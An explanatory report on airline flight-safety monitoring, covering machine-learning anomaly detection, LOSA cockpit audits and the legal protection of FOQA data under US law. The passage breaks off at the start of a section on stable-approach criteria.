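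Researchers hope machine learning can find dangers that nobody has written a rule for. In one approach, called anomaly detection, they train a model on flights and use it to pick out the ones that look different.

In *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation*, Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues (2026) tried this at NASA's Ames Research Center. They used 16,000 of 99,000 flights, with ten parameters recorded about once a second over 160 seconds of final approach. Their models, called autoencoders, compress each flight's roughly 1,600 numbers into a much smaller set and then try to reconstruct the originals. A model that has learned normal approaches should reconstruct another normal approach well and an unusual one poorly, so a large reconstruction error marks a flight as anomalous.

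Neural networks tend to learn slow changes first and can miss sharp ones. To counter this, researchers in one study first converted the data into combinations of sine and cosine waves. Models with this step did better than conventional ones. It remained unclear whether letting the model adjust the waves during training helped.

Experts had labelled three kinds of anomaly in the data: late flaps, deviations from the approach path and abnormal speeds. The models did not use these labels in training, which makes the test more realistic. Finding these anomalies without rules is an achievement, but the FAA's 2004 list already has rules for all three, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would find a danger nobody had thought of.

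False alarms could also make such a system impractical. Suppose, using invented rates, that one flight in 1,000 contains a real hazard, and a detector catches 90% of the hazards but also flags 2% of normal flights. Out of 20,000 flights in a quarter, it would find 18 of the 20 hazardous ones and raise about 400 false alarms. If each alert took half an hour to check, an analyst would need more than 200 hours to check them all. Each alert would also be harder to judge, because an exceedance shows which rule the flight broke, while a large reconstruction error shows only that the flight was unusual.

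Measuring a detector's false-alarm rate is hard because someone has to know which flights were normal. Simulation makes this easier because researchers know which flights they gave faults. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) simulated drone missions and introduced faults, sometimes shutting off an actuator in mid-flight so that the drone crashed. To learn this about real flights, an airline would need experts to review a large random sample, including many flights that the detector had not flagged.

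A flight can also be dangerous without being unusual. If nearly every crew rushes the approach into a particular airport, a model trained on those flights will treat rushed approaches there as normal. An exceedance rule would still flag them, because its threshold doesn't depend on what other crews do.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, started instead from the hard landing, an event airlines already define. They argue that early research on exceedances overlooked the relationships between parameters. That may be true, but the criticism applies less to current airline practice, since most of the trigger rules CASA describes combine several conditions.

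The researchers used recordings from 704 Airbus A320 flights and called a landing hard if vertical acceleration reached 1.5 g. They extracted statistics and physical measures, such as the descent rate below 20 feet, from the last 30 seconds before touchdown. Language models handle raw numbers poorly, so the researchers converted the values into descriptions such as "high" and "low". They also gave the language model a prediction from CatBoost, a conventional machine-learning classifier, along with the normal and hard landings in the data most similar to the flight being classified. The language model then classified the flight and generated a written explanation.

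Xu and colleagues report competitive accuracy and reasonable explanations. Written explanations would save analysts time, since older methods produce charts that an expert has to interpret. But a fluent explanation could make it easier to forget that the recording doesn't contain the pilot's reasons. The model also inherits the threshold, so landings at 1.49 g and 1.51 g fall into opposite classes even if the pilots flew them almost identically.

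### Did feedback change how pilots flew?

Even perfect event detection may not make flying safer. Lowe and colleagues tested whether telling pilots about exceedances reduced them. They studied the Learjet 60 fleet of the FAA's Office of Aviation System Standards, which employs about 180 pilots. The data covered 5,194 flights between July 2006 and November 2010, about 98 a month.

The office monitored about 53 kinds of event. The researchers chose two common ones whose definitions had not changed: high descent rates between 400 and 1,200 feet, and high speed below 10,000 feet. Every few months, the office sent its pilots a bulletin explaining what the recordings had shown, why it was risky and how to avoid it. The researchers treated each bulletin that mentioned one of the two events as an intervention.

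The researchers used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a change in a series of measurements after a known date. Exceedances had been falling steadily since the program began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made almost any bulletin look effective. They first modelled the downward trend and the influence of earlier months on later ones, then tested whether each bulletin preceded a further, lasting drop.

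| Event | Bulletins tested | Followed by a significant fall | Followed by a significant rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High descent rate, 400 to 1,200 feet | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| High speed below 10,000 feet | 9 | 2 | 0 |

With 20 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, either a rise or a fall. There were seven, all falls, which is hard to dismiss as luck. Still, the other 13 bulletins had no detectable effect, and the researchers withheld the monthly rates to protect confidentiality, so readers can't tell how large the falls were relative to the starting rates.

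Lowe and colleagues conclude that the feedback produced the reductions, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest, partly because of when the bulletins went out. The bulletins reported increases from the previous quarter, and an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If the true rate is 5% of flights, the fleet's roughly 290 flights a quarter should produce about 15 exceedances, and chance will typically move the count up or down by about four. If the office sends a bulletin after a quarter with 20, the next quarter will probably look better even if no pilot reads it. The statistical model should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

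The study also had no control group, meaning a similar fleet whose pilots received no bulletins, so the improvement could have come from other changes at the same time, such as better training or different routes. Other business jets were improving too. In one group of corporate FOQA programs, the share of flights with an event fell from 13.0% in 2007 to 9.5% in 2010, according to AeroSafety World (2011), Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. *C-FOQA Data Show Continued Improvement* (Darby, 2013) reports that it kept falling in 2011. But these companies were also monitoring their pilots, so their figures don't show what would have happened without a program. FOQA may have been working in all of them, or something else may have been making all business jets safer.

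The corporate figures also show how unreliable such comparisons can be. AeroSafety World (2010) put the average event rate from the start of the program to the end of 2008 at 15.8%. But the 2011 article gives 10.6% for 2006, 13.0% for 2007 and 12.7% for 2008, which cannot average 15.8%. New event definitions or a different mix of aircraft might explain the gap.

The FAA office could easily have run a better test. Its pilots worked from six bases, so it could have sent each bulletin to three bases chosen at random and waited a few months before sending it to the others. Even without staggering the bulletins, the researchers could have compared the events that a bulletin mentioned with those it left out. If both had fallen equally, the bulletin probably wasn't the reason. They could also have checked descent rates just above 1,200 feet to see whether pilots were flying gentler approaches or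 only descending steeply earlier.

### What the recordings miss

Some dangers never become events because the aircraft doesn't record the right parameter. Airliners sound a warning horn if the crew starts a takeoff with the controls set wrongly. The FAA's sample rule reconstructs this warning from the flaps, speed brakes and throttle. A wrong trim setting can also set off the horn, but some aircraft don't record trim, so the rule could miss a warning that sounded in the cockpit.

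The recorder also has very little information about other aircraft. The FAA recommends counting TCAS traffic advisories and resolution advisories as separate events. But if two aircraft passed close to each other without triggering either alert, neither recording would produce an event under these rules.

The airline usually has to ask the crew why they did something. A call from the gatekeeper can help, and CASA notes that pilots often respond by filing a safety report. Without the crew's account, analysts have to guess. For example, one of the FAA's sample events is meant to find landings that air traffic control told the crew to abandon. The recorder doesn't store the controller's instruction, so the rule looks for abandoned landings in which the aircraft was at the right speed and on the correct path, and attributes the decision to the controller. But a crew that saw a truck on the runway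 and climbed away on its own initiative would produce the same data.

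## Cockpit observation in Line Operations Safety Audits

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), an observer sits behind the pilots on an ordinary flight and writes down what made it difficult, what the crew got wrong and how they responded. The observer would know, for example, whether the pilots abandoned a landing because of a truck on the runway or because a controller told them to.

Pilots can't report an error they never noticed, and flight data monitoring won't show it as an exceedance unless it moves the aircraft past a threshold. Pilots also have little reason to report a problem they handled well. According to the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), crew reports and FOQA both start from outcomes, whereas an observer records every phase of the flight regardless of the outcome.

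Observers can also notice shortcuts that have become routine. Crews who work around a clumsy procedure every day may stop thinking of this as a deviation and never report it, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002). As a rough test, the FAA suggests that if 5% of crews leave out a required callout, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50% do, it probably lies with the procedure.

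The method began when Delta Air Lines, having trained its pilots in crew resource management (cockpit teamwork), wanted to know whether they practised it on real flights. In 1994 the psychologist Robert Helmreich and his group at the University of Texas studied 480 Delta flights, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005). Observations at Delta and other airlines showed that crews worked together quite differently on real flights than in training. In the late 1990s, the group and Continental Airlines began recording threats and errors as well.

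### Threats, errors and undesired aircraft states

Observers sort what they see using a model called threat and error management. A threat is something outside the crew's influence that complicates the flight and needs their attention, such as a thunderstorm or a late change of runway. Other people's mistakes count as threats too. If ground staff load too little fuel and the pilots notice, the observer records a threat, not a crew error.

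An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what the crew or the airline intended. ICAO lists five types: deliberately breaking a rule, carrying out a procedure wrongly, miscommunicating, lacking knowledge or flying skill, and taking an unnecessary risk where no rule applies.

The crew may trap an error, meaning they catch it before it does harm. They may also make it worse, or fail to respond because they didn't notice it or chose to ignore it. The error then proves inconsequential, leads to another error, or puts the aircraft in an undesired state. An undesired state is a position, speed or configuration that needlessly reduces safety, such as an altitude deviation. The crew can still correct it before it becomes an incident or accident.

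In one of the FAA's training cases, a captain lets the speed fall 15 knots too low while turning on a visual approach. The first officer points this out and the captain speeds up. The observer should record one error, which nobody caught in time, and one undesired aircraft state, which the crew corrected.

### Coding one flight

ICAO's sample form describes a Boeing 757 flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. The first officer, who had one month's experience on the type, was at the controls. The captain was friendly but rushed, and distracted the first officer with casual conversation. He also didn't mention in his briefing that construction had closed the last 2,000 feet of the runway.

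The first officer forgot to set the markers on his airspeed indicator for takeoff, then skipped the checklist item that would have revealed this. He noticed during the takeoff roll. Once airborne, he called too early for the flaps to be raised, and the captain waited to raise them until the aircraft was fast enough. Near Los Angeles, a controller changed their runway because of a slow aircraft ahead. The captain reprogrammed the flight computer and told the first officer to concentrate on flying.

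| Event | Category | Response and outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the runway closed | Threat | Mismanaged: the crew had no plan for a rejected takeoff |
| Airspeed markers not set | Procedural error | Failed to respond; led to another error |
| Checklist item skipped | Procedural error | Failed to respond; inconsequential |
| Early call to raise the flaps | Procedural error | Trapped by the captain; inconsequential |
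| Late runway change | Threat | Managed |

Flight data would have shown very little of this. The approach met the airline's criteria at 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and the crew would have had little reason to file a report.

The codes don't capture everything either. The observer recorded that "nobody" detected the unset markers, although the first officer notices them in the narrative. Some codes also require guesswork. The observer classed the pilots' failure to cross-check altitude changes during the climb as deliberate because it happened several times, but it could also have been a habit that neither pilot was aware of.

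### Running an audit

*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) defines the method by ten characteristics. A pilots' federation official told Flight Safety Foundation that six of them protect the pilots. Managers and the pilots' union jointly announce the audit and promise that nobody will use the observations for discipline. At some airlines, each side lists acceptable observers, and the airline picks from the names on both lists. Most observers are the airline's own pilots, but the FAA suggests bringing in 10 to 20% from outside because outsiders notice hazards that staff have grown used to.

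Observers train for two or three days, make one or two trial observations and review them with a trainer. Before observing a flight, the observer asks the crew for permission. If they refuse, she tries another flight without questioning their decision. She takes brief notes and fills in the form later, leaving out names, dates and flight numbers. She interrupts only if she thinks the flight is in serious and immediate danger. If the pilots ask how they did, she politely declines to tell them.

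Analysts then check the codes against each narrative. A group of managers and pilot representatives compares the recorded errors with the airline's manuals. If an observer recorded an error because the crew omitted a callout that no manual requires, the group deletes that error. The airline receives a list of targets, such as fewer checklist errors, and has to work out how to meet them. The FAA recommends repeating the audit every three years to see whether the changes worked.

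### What observers found

Helmreich and his colleagues presented results from 1,310 flights at US airlines in October 2004. Flight Safety Foundation gives these figures:

| Finding | Share of flights |
| --- | --- |
| At least one threat | 90% |
| A threat from air traffic control | 47% |
| A threat from the weather | 40% |
| An aircraft malfunction or known equipment fault | 23% |
| At least one crew error | 64% |
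| A crew error resulting from a mismanaged threat | 22% |

Crews mismanaged 14% of the threats from air traffic control, and two thirds of those cases occurred during descent, approach and landing. On 42% of all flights, crews made errors, but none of those errors resulted from a mismanaged threat. An airline that worked only on external threats would therefore leave many errors unaddressed.

The best-documented before-and-after comparison comes from an airline that used the method early. ICAO reports results from 100 flight segments there between 1996 and 1998. The airline used the first observations to revise its checklists, approach rules and training.

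| Measure | 1996 | 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors that crews trapped | 15% | 55% |
| Checklist errors | 25% | 15% |
| Approaches that did not meet the stability criteria | 34.2% | 13.1% |

ICAO credits the airline's changes, but it reports no comparison group and doesn't say how many of the 100 segments came from each year. If each year had 50, chance is unlikely to explain the fall in unstable approaches, but it could easily explain the fall in checklist errors, assuming the percentages are shares of flights.

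ICAO also seems to contradict itself about the criteria behind the approach figures. It says the 1998 criteria were stricter, but also that the airline replaced its "perfect approach" standard with one that allowed tolerances, which sounds more lenient. The airline's flight recordings showed a similar decline, so observer error probably doesn't explain it, but a change of definition could have affected both sources.

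The rise in trapped errors is the most impressive result and perhaps the hardest to interpret, because the airline taught its pilots error management between the two sets of observations. Pilots who learn to announce their corrections give an observer more to record, even if they catch no more errors than before. The training could still have helped, since Continental found that crews who said their actions aloud made fewer mistakes with the automation.

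This airline's figures suggest that crews do not catch most errors, although Flight Safety Foundation, citing ICAO, states that they do. Crews caught only 15% of errors in 1996, yet 85% of errors across 1996 and 1998 were harmless. Unless far fewer errors were harmless in 1996 than in 1998, crews did not catch most of the harmless errors in 1996. The fact that an error was harmless is therefore poor evidence that the crew was skilful.

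Flight Safety Foundation describes another comparison from a US airline, with audits three years apart. Unstable approaches that crews continued below 1,000 feet fell by 70%, and the share of errors trapped doubled. The Foundation gives no sample sizes. These results are more than 20 years old, although the FAA still listed its 2006 guidance as active in April 2026.

### Do crews behave differently when someone is watching?

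The FAA warns that pilots who think managers are spying on them may give an "angel" performance. Practitioners reply that crews behave normally once they trust the promise of no punishment. According to ICAO, the Texas group had conducted more than 6,000 observations by 2002, and no airline had used one to discipline a pilot. Captain Don Gunther of Continental told Flight Safety Foundation that pilots at first agreed to be observed because they were promised they would not be punished. In later audits, most openly welcomed the observers after seeing the airline make improvements.

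Crews may fly better than usual when observed, though they still made errors on 64% of observed flights. They can easily read a checklist properly for one flight, but it is much harder to stop making mistakes they don't notice, so audits probably undercount deliberate shortcuts more than unintentional errors. Crews can also refuse an observer, and those with the worst habits may be the most likely to do so.

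Airlines could test this with flight data by comparing exceedances on observed flights with those on similar unobserved ones. The forms don't include dates or flight numbers, so an analyst couldn't match them to recordings afterwards. But the airline could give the gatekeeper a list of the observed flights and ask only for the total exceedances in each group.

### Do observers agree?

Joseph and Moulin (2005), in *L.O.S.A.N.G.E. Line Operations Safety Analysis using Naturalistically Gathered Expertise*, reviewed the method for the French civil aviation authority. They doubted that anyone could classify errors reliably just by watching. If a pilot uses the wrong words on the radio, he may have forgotten the procedure, never learned it or deliberately ignored it, and an observer can't see which. They also pointed out that a crew may sensibly leave a trivial error alone to save attention for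 something more important, but the model treats this as a failure to respond.

One recommendation is for the observer to ask the pilots for their reasons afterwards, but practitioners fear this would make the flight feel like a test. Until someone resolves this, counts of visible events, such as skipped checklist items, deserve more trust than the sorting of errors into five types.

Another of their criticisms, that the model implies external threats cause every error, seems mistaken. ICAO's form lets the observer record that an error was not linked to a threat, as the observer did for the unset airspeed markers.

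Practitioners rely on training and data checks to keep observers consistent. Gunther said non-pilots made about 15% of Continental's observations, with "very little difference" in content and grading. The Texas form has observers rate crews from 1 to 4 on qualities such as leadership, so the FAA's claim that observers record facts without judging performance isn't quite true of that form.

Analysts can correct a wrong code, but they can't add an event that the observer missed. An airline could measure the problem by having all its observers code the same video of a simulated flight, then publishing how often they agreed.

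### Cost and sample size

Most airlines that held audits after 2001 hired the LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation founded by James Klinect of the Texas group. Its fees in 2005 were typically $50,000 to $100,000, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Joseph and Moulin put the cost of an audit at about €350,000, but the two estimates may not cover the same things. The whole process takes 6 to 12 months. An audit of 300 flights that includes international routes needs 20 to 25 observers.

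Even so, the samples are small. The FAA recommends at least 50 observations per fleet. If 8 of 50 flights have an unstable approach, the estimate is 16%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 29%. The FAA's own hypothetical example shows how this could mislead an airline. Unstable approaches fall from 16% in one audit to 12% in the next, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. If each audit covered n flights, the standard error of the difference would be

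√[(0.16 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.88) / n] = √(0.24 / n).

A four-point fall is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which requires about 576 flights in each audit. With 300 flights in each, the fall would be only 1.4 standard errors, so the airline couldn't rule out chance.

Rare precursors are even harder to catch. If an airline with 300,000 flights a year audits 300 every three years, it observes one flight in 3,000. A precursor that occurs once in a thousand flights would have a 74% chance of not appearing in the audit.

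Airlines can partly compensate by sending observers where reports or recordings already suggest problems. Continental did something similar in 1998, when it audited its South American routes to see how its procedures worked around mountainous airports. The FAA also suggests using FOQA to track unstable approaches between audits, although no recorder can show how often an airline's captains forget to mention a closed stretch of runway.

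## Pilot unions and the protection of safety data

Pilot unions wanted guarantees before they let airlines analyse flight recordings, because the recorder runs on every flight and pilots can't opt out of it as they can turn away a LOSA observer or decide not to file a report. Airlines and unions have had agreements about the use of flight data since the first flight data recorders of the late 1950s, according to a 1993 Flight Safety Foundation study for the FAA.

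### What pilots feared

Suppose a pilot accidentally breaks a speed or altitude rule on one flight in 200, and flies 300 times a year. Hardly anyone would notice without continuous recording, but with it she has a 78% chance of leaving evidence of at least one violation in a given year. If her colleagues are no better, an inspector or a hostile manager with access to the recordings could find evidence against most of the airline's pilots.

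When GAO studied FOQA in 1997, the major airlines and their pilots' unions agreed that fear of punishment, publicity and lawsuits was holding it back.

John O'Brien, director of engineering and air safety at the Air Line Pilots Association, told Flight Safety Foundation that managers worried about FAA access to the data "much more" than his members did. He thought lawsuits were the biggest threat. They were unlikely to hurt an individual pilot directly, but they could frighten airlines into closing their programs.

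Airlines and pilots ended up with a different protection against each of these dangers:

| Protection | Whom it restrains | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour agreement and gatekeeper | The airline | The airline may still act on facts it learns elsewhere |
| 14 CFR 13.401, a federal regulation | The FAA, when it punishes violations | Criminal or deliberate acts; programs without FAA approval |
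| 49 U.S.C. 40123, a statute, and 14 CFR Part 193, the regulation that implements it | The FAA and other federal agencies, when someone asks them for information | Misconduct; court orders; the same facts from another source |
| Court privilege or protective order | People suing the airline | A judge decides case by case |

A pilot needs separate protections from the FAA, her airline and the courts. The FAA's promise not to punish her doesn't stop the airline from firing her, and a promise from either one doesn't bind a judge.

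### The airline and the gatekeeper

In a typical labour agreement, the airline promises not to discipline crew members on the basis of flight data or use the data as evidence in any proceeding. It also promises to de-identify the data as soon as possible, usually within seven days. Unions had some leverage because the FAA's demonstration project gave airlines recorders and software only after their pilots' union had agreed to the program. Alaska Airlines had started monitoring without such an agreement, and didn't qualify for the project's equipment until April 1998.

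The gatekeeper is what makes the airline's promise credible, because managers can't punish a pilot they can't identify. Suppose the software finds that an airliner banked to 62 degrees during an approach, steep enough for an airline to consider calling the crew. A call might go like this:

1. The analyst sees the recorded values, the aircraft type and the airport, but no names. She checks that the bank angle is real by comparing it with the change in heading.
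2. The recording shows a sudden roll and a pilot turning the controls against it. The aircraft may have hit the turbulent wake of a larger jet, which the recording can't confirm. She asks the gatekeeper to find out.
3. The gatekeeper looks up the flight number and date, which the airline stores separately, and matches them to the crew roster.
4. He phones both pilots, explains what the recording shows and asks what happened.
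5. They tell him that they were close behind a heavy jet and that a controller had asked them to keep their speed up. He passes this on to the monitoring team without their names.
6. The team checks whether other flights have had the same trouble at that airport and, if so, takes it up with air traffic control.
7. The airline deletes the details that link the flight to the crew, and keeps the event in its statistics.

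The call would be less comfortable if the pilots had caused the roll themselves. The gatekeeper might talk it through with them or refer them for extra training. O'Brien said the union's existing procedures covered such cases, and that without them there would be no FOQA program. The pilots would also have good reason to file an ASAP report, because the gatekeeper couldn't protect them if a controller had seen the aircraft swerve and told the FAA.

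This arrangement makes it hard to spot a pilot who has repeated problems. If a captain has a serious exceedance in March and another in September, the airline will have deleted his name from the first before it discovers the second. Only the gatekeeper could connect them, and only if he remembers the first call. Airlines have other ways to find weak pilots, such as regular simulator tests, but pilots may fly quite differently when they know they are being tested.

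Airlines also have a legal reason to delete raw data. O'Brien advised them to analyse it quickly and keep only the trends, so that their files would contain "all positive information", showing that they had found a problem and fixed it. This is good advice for an airline that expects to be sued, but it leaves later analysts without the raw data they would need to check whether the fix worked as well as the files suggest.

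Unions can also withdraw their cooperation, as pilots at several airlines had done with ASAP by 2009. Pilots who stay in a program may still have doubts about it. Lowe and colleagues found ambivalence about FOQA among the pilots they surveyed for their study of the FAA's Learjet 60 fleet.

### The FAA as enforcer

In February 1995 the head of the FAA, David Hinson, wrote to the Air Line Pilots Association and the airlines' trade association. He promised that the FAA would not use information from an airline's FOQA program to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees. To qualify, an airline had to have procedures for correcting the problems it found.

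Under Hinson's letter, the FAA kept the right to use the same facts if it got them elsewhere, including from the crash-protected recorder that the law already required. For example, that recorder and the one used for flight data monitoring both store airspeed, but the letter protected only the monitoring recorder's copy.

A later administrator could also have withdrawn the letter, so airlines and unions wanted a regulation. The FAA's lawyers didn't think they could write one without exceptions. They argued that the agency had a legal duty to be able to act if the data showed that an aircraft was unfit to fly or a pilot was unqualified. The unions replied that the FAA had already made an unconditional promise about cockpit voice recorders. It may not use the recordings in any case against a pilot's licence or to impose a civil penalty.

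While the two sides argued, some unions hesitated to sign agreements, and existing agreements came under strain. Captain Terry Clark, director of flight safety at Alaska Airlines, predicted that a bad rule would leave no airline with "a single QAR" (quick access recorder). Jeff Bayless, who managed FOQA at United, expected the program to end as soon as anyone wanted to use it for enforcement.

The FAA finally issued the regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, in late 2001. The FAA will not use data from an airline's approved program in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA aggregate data.

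The exception for deliberate acts is reasonable, but it is hard to apply to flight data. Suppose a pilot descends below the lowest altitude allowed on an approach before he can see the runway. He may have misread the chart, or he may have broken the rule on purpose, hoping to find the runway under the cloud. The recording could be identical in both cases. The gatekeeper may be the only person who hears the pilot's explanation, and a pilot who took the risk deliberately has a strong reason to say that he misread the chart. The exception therefore probably matters most when there is other evidence, such as a first officer who objected at the time.

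### The public

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The act doesn't cover private companies, so airlines kept their flight data at their own offices, and FAA inspectors had to go there to look at the trends.

One of the Freedom of Information Act's nine exemptions covers confidential commercial information, and the FAA had used it before to withhold safety information that airlines had volunteered. But agencies can generally choose to release exempt records, and in 1993 Attorney General Janet Reno urged them to do so whenever possible. An airline that objected would have had to sue the FAA to stop the release.

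Congress removed this discretion in 1996. Section 40123 forbids the FAA to disclose voluntarily provided safety information if disclosure would discourage people from providing it. The ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which includes FOIA. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) set out the detailed rules, Part 193.

Part 193 doesn't protect anything automatically. The FAA has to issue an order for each program, and before it does so it must make five findings, set out in the eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, part of the online edition of federal regulations:

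- people provide the information voluntarily;
- it concerns safety or security;
- disclosure would discourage people from providing it;
- it helps the FAA to do its job;
- withholding it is consistent with the FAA's responsibility for safety.

The FAA has kept adding to what it protects. For example, its *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information As Protected* (2023) widened the protection of crew reports.

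The protection does not stop the FAA from releasing the same facts if it learns them another way. The FAA may also share protected information with another agency that has a safety or security need for it and promises in writing to keep it confidential. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA asks whoever submitted it whether they object. The FAA then releases it only if both the FAA and the submitter agree, or if a court orders it to.

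All of this applies only to information in the hands of the government. A plaintiff can skip the FAA and ask the airline.

### The courts

During discovery, the stage before a civil trial in a US federal court, each side has to give the other almost any relevant information it asks for. This includes highly confidential documents, unless they are privileged, meaning the law exempts them. A judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see a document and what they may do with it.

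Precursor data would make strong evidence against an airline. Suppose an airline's recordings show 40 steep approaches to an airport in the year before one of its aircraft crashes there. The safety manager collected the recordings to fix the problem, but a lawyer for the victims' families could use them to argue that the airline knew about it. An airline that never monitored its flights would have no such recordings to hand over, so discovery can put the more careful company at a disadvantage. That disadvantage should shrink as monitoring becomes normal, because juries may then wonder why an airline chose not to do it.

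By late 1997, GAO had found no case of anyone demanding FOQA data, but it described two in which airlines tried to protect similar material. One followed a crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, in July 1994. The airline claimed a "self-critical evaluation" privilege, which some courts recognise for an organisation's honest analysis of its own failings. The judge rejected the claim and ordered the airline to produce the documents. Three weeks later, the court issued a protective order that limited how the plaintiffs could use them.

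The second case followed the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. Four of the 163 people on board survived. The investigators blamed the crew, who had planned the approach poorly and continued it despite many signs that they shouldn't. The plaintiffs wanted reports from American's early version of ASAP. In 1997 the federal court in Florida also rejected the self-critical evaluation privilege, but created a new privilege for the ASAP reports.

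The new privilege was "qualified", so plaintiffs could overcome it, but they first had to show that they needed the reports and would suffer hardship without them. The judge would then read the reports in private and weigh the plaintiffs' interests against the value of confidentiality. The Cali plaintiffs didn't show both need and hardship, so the reports stayed secret.

The airlines were pleased with the decision, but it came from a trial court and didn't bind other courts. It also concerned crew reports, not flight recordings. Some people in the industry wanted Congress to settle the question by statute. Others feared that if Congress rejected such a bill, judges would infer that the data deserved no protection.

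O'Brien thought the industry should go ahead anyway, because he believed that the discovery rules were unlikely to change and that the safety benefits were worth the risk. He was probably right, but this was an easier position for a union to take than for an airline, which would have to pay any damages.

### The 2026 order

The newest protection covers the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which evolved from the executive board of ASIAS. Its members include airlines, unions, manufacturers and the FAA, and it has one chair from industry and one from government. Members submit problems that affect more than one company to a central registry. If the USAST agrees that a problem is real, it may ask a specialist group, such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, to find a remedy.

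The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed keeping information confidential, including the problems that USAST members submit, the minutes of their meetings and their early analyses. An issue could become public once the USAST had validated it and approved it for release, but would otherwise stay confidential indefinitely. Trade groups such as NATA (2025), which represents aviation businesses, stressed the importance of this protection.

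The proposal also covered whether and how a company had adopted a safety measure that the USAST recommended, and what the results were. The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) had already protected the information that airlines gave the FAA about their voluntary compliance with that team's recommendations.

The proposal excluded possible crimes, substance abuse, falsification, and reckless or intentional misconduct, much as ASAP does. It also excluded information that would "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility", which is vaguer than any of the grounds for rejecting an ASAP report. Most human errors involve some lack of care, so a cautious airline lawyer could read the phrase as a reason to submit nothing that involves human error.

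The FAA issued the final order, Order 8070.2, on October 28, 2026, according to the list of recent orders in the FAA's *News Stories*. The trade news site AVweb reports that the order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether members have adopted recommended improvements. Anything that members outside the FAA submit voluntarily will generally be exempt from disclosure under FOIA. Exclusions from protection include possible crimes, falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and "certain other misconduct". The FAA may still release de-identified or combined information to explain a rule change or warn the aviation community.

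### The case against secrecy

A passenger therefore can't use FOIA to learn from these records whether an airline has declined a safety measure that industry experts recommended. If she dies in an accident that the measure would have prevented, her family may have to sue to learn that the airline had declined it.

Don Phillips, who covered transport for *The Washington Post*, made the best-known objections in a 1998 essay for Flight Safety Foundation. He wanted to know about an unsafe practice once an airline had discovered it. He didn't want raw flight data, which his newspaper couldn't have interpreted, and he accepted that airlines needed some protection from FAA enforcement. He argued that by the time the story came out, the airline would usually be fixing the problem and could take credit for that. If the airline kept quiet, a frustrated employee would eventually leak the story, and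 the airline would look guilty.

Phillips found it morally odd for airlines to say that sharing data would save lives, but that they might not share it if doing so could embarrass them or get them sued. James McKenna, an editor at *Aviation Week & Space Technology*, was harsher. He called the fear of disclosure a "red herring" and thought an airline should share its data and let its lawyers explain to a jury why it had to.

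The FAA faced similar objections when it wrote Part 193. It received 34 comments, including some from newspapers and a press freedom group. One critic called it paternalistic to withhold information because the public might misunderstand it. The FAA agreed that this would be a bad reason, but said it was protecting the data because the industry feared being misunderstood and would otherwise withhold it. Congress had also said that the public would lose nothing, since it wasn't getting this information anyway.

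This reasoning lets the industry decide what stays secret, because an airline's statement that it won't share data unless the FAA keeps it confidential becomes the main evidence for keeping it confidential. If the FAA could have required the data, as some critics suggested, the public loses something through that confidentiality.

The FAA replied that companies tend to report exactly what a rule requires and nothing more. This argument is convincing for crew reports, since nobody can force a pilot to be candid, but less so for flight recordings, which don't depend on candour. Still, an airline that resented a mandatory program could set loose thresholds for flagging events and investigate very little. Thomas Longridge, who ran the FAA's demonstration project, expected airlines to do only the minimum if the agency made FOQA compulsory.

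FOQA has grown from four US airlines in 1997 to 57 operators now, which fits the industry's account that the protections increased participation. But recorders also became cheaper and data easier to collect, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the law.

The critics' best evidence is NASA's reporting system, because crews keep filing reports there even though NASA publishes them, with names removed. However, those reports come from individuals, who have little to lose once their names are gone. An airline has a reputation to protect, and readers might recognise it from its routes and aircraft even if it isn't named. NASA's experience probably shows that the FAA could safely publish more crew reports, but it isn't evidence that airlines would keep sharing flight data if the FAA published that too.

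Some investigators disagree with the critics. The NTSB endorsed Part 193, although its own access to pooled ASIAS data is restricted.

Some critics asked the FAA to at least publish de-identified summaries. The FAA wouldn't promise this for every program, because it expected some companies to drop out if it did. It chose to decide program by program, so that participants would know in advance what it might release.

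Under the 2025 proposal, the USAST would decide which of its members' problems were ready for publication. Its members include the companies that might be embarrassed, and outsiders couldn't tell whether an unpublished problem was still under study or the members preferred not to discuss it. The FAA could reduce suspicion that members were withholding problems by publishing a few numbers each year, such as how many problems members submitted, how many the USAST rejected, and how many had waited more than a year for a decision. It could do this without naming airlines or describing individual flights.

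## Unstable approaches in flight data and pilot surveys

Once airlines and unions had agreed on how to protect flight data, managers could measure how often crews broke a particular rule, such as the one on unstable approaches. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is outside set limits on speed, descent rate, path or configuration (the position of the flaps and landing gear) at a set height, known as a gate. Most airlines tell the crew to go around, which means to stop descending, climb away and try again. Recordings show that crews nearly always land anyway, but they don't show why, so Flight Safety Foundation commissioned a survey of pilots.

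### What counts as stable

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint the criteria that the Foundation published in 2000. An aircraft should be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. The main criteria are:

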